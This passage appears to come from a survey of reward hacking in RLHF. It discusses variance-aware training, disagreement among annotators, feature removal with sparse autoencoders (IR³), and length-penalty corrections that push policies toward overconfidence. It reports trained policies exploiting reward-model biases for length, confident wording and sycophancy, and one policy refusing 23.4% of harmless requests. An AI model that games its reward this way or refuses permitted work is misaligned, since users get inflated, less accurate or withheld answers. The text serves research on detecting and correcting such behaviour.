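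They tested the method by training GPT-2 with ten reward models based on Gemma 2B, producing 80 policies with variance-aware training and 80 with ordinary PPO. They used a larger reward model's scores as a proxy for true quality. Variance-aware training reduced the share of policies that scored below the starting model from 29% to 5%. The average score was 0.34 with variance-aware training and 0.31 with ordinary PPO, a difference that chance could explain.

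The benefit also shrank when the variances were similar across outputs. In tests on a small Qwen model, ordinary training runs had 4.5 times the variance of variance-aware runs with a 1-to-100 scoring scale. The ratio fell to 1.8 with a 1-to-10 scale, where the uncertainty varied less between outputs.

Part of the added stability may come from a stronger KL penalty overall. Ordinary training gave the penalty a weight of 1, while the variance-aware version used the variance as the weight. If a scorer gives a range from 40 to 70, with every value equally likely, the variance is 75, and training penalises movement away from the reference model 75 times as strongly. That would make results more uniform even if the variance held no useful information about which scores to trust.

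### Disagreement among annotators

People can also disagree about what makes an answer good, and a reward model that returns one number does not show this disagreement. Distributional preference learning, proposed by Siththaranjan and colleagues, instead represents the variation among annotators. More data can settle what the average annotator prefers without making annotators agree.

Aversion to variation among annotators' scores discourages exploits that please some people at others' expense, but it can also favour evasive answers. Suppose half of the annotators give a frank answer on a divisive subject 8 points and the rest give it 2, while everyone gives a vague answer 4.5. The frank answer has the higher mean, 5, but subtracting half a standard deviation lowers it to 3.5, below the vague answer's unchanged 4.5. If all annotators overrate confident writing, their scores will not show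 that error.

Banerjee and colleagues simulated annotator variation by asking language models to represent a diverse population and rate the aesthetic value of texts. They told each model to return a range of scores and to widen it where people would disagree. For Mistral 7B with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the rater, variance-aware training reduced the share of policies that scored below the starting model from 36% to 7%, again with no clear change in the average. But the researchers defined the true score as the middle of the same range. If the whole simulated population overrated a text, the error would therefore be included in the true score.

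### Removing the features that a policy exploits

If all the models share an error, a developer can try to identify the feature that causes it and change the score. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, do this after a policy has finished training, in four steps:

1. They collect responses from the policy before and after training. A new network learns to pick out the one response from the trained policy among four from the earlier one. Its score for a response estimates how strongly training favoured it.
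2. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another network's internal activity into a small number of active features, to split this score into a sum of contributions.
3. They compare the contributions on known examples of hacking with their usual size. A feature becomes suspect if its average contribution to those examples is positive and more than two standard deviations above normal.
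4. They train the policy further on a score that omits the suspect contributions or subtracts a multiple of them.

Suppose an exploit scores 6 and an honest answer scores 2. If 5 of the exploit's points come from a suspect feature and none of the honest answer's do, removing that feature's contribution leaves the exploit with 1 point and puts the honest answer ahead. No increasing transform of the original scores could reverse the ranking this way. The method can because it uses the answers' content and labelled examples, while a transform uses only each answer's total score.

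The researchers tested the method in a synthetic setting with a second score that they treated as the truth. Ordinary training left the average training score 1.86 points above the true score. Clipping the reward reduced the gap to 1.48, a stronger KL penalty to 1.42, and subtracting the suspect contributions to 0.41. The true score also rose, from 3.52 to 4.38. In a separate test on excessive caution, the model refused 8.2% of harmless requests, down from 23.4%.

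The method requires about 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking, so the developer must already have some idea of what to look for. It also repairs a policy only after training has produced the problem. A suspect feature may also be useful in some answers. In the test on excessive length, the suspect features included unnecessary caveats, but an answer about medicine may need a caveat.

### Corrections that move the pressure elsewhere

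Removing one source of inflated scores can make another more attractive. Suppose a starting model gives long answers 10% of the time, overconfident answers 10% of the time and plain answers otherwise, all of equal true quality. The reward model adds 3 points for length and 2 for confidence. If β is 1 and training reaches the best policy, the shares change as follows:

| Correction | Long answers | Overconfident answers | Plain answers |
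|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 21% | 23% |
| Remove the bonus for length | 6% | 45% | 49% |

The correction reduces the total share of overrated answers from 77% to 45%, but overconfident answers become more than twice as common because the long answers no longer compete with them. The score of the overconfident answers has not changed.

*Reward Bias Substitution* reports a similar shift in real training runs. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens in an answer, with four runs at each setting. The table compares the runs with no penalty to those with the 8-point penalty.

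| Measure | No length penalty | Highest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Stated confidence also became a worse guide to whether an answer was correct, while accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and open-ended accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the shift. Confidence probably rose because leaving out hedges shortens answers and reward models tend to favour confident wording. But the penalty may also have removed text that helped the model answer correctly, so increased confidence may not explain all of the fall in open-ended accuracy.

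Checking the corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers cannot rule out such a shift. The researchers prove that the results can be the same whether the correction succeeds, causes a shift to another bias, or removes something useful, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in the set. The proof keeps the reward model, the correction and the test set the same and changes only the starting model. Different starting models lead to different trained policies, which may exploit features that the test set did not reveal.

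One published correction for length bias reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models, when answers to all prompts were pooled. Among answers to the same prompt, however, four of the five corrected models favoured shorter answers, and three of those four had a stronger length bias than before the correction. Using one of the corrected models to choose among several answers to school mathematics problems lowered accuracy by 3.6 points.

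The researchers therefore recommend applying the corrected reward to at least two different starting models, by training or best-of-n. They also recommend measuring true quality along with changes in length, confidence and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user). None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with all the evidence needed to confirm success. These measurements would still cover only the chosen features, so the policy could exploit one that nobody measured.
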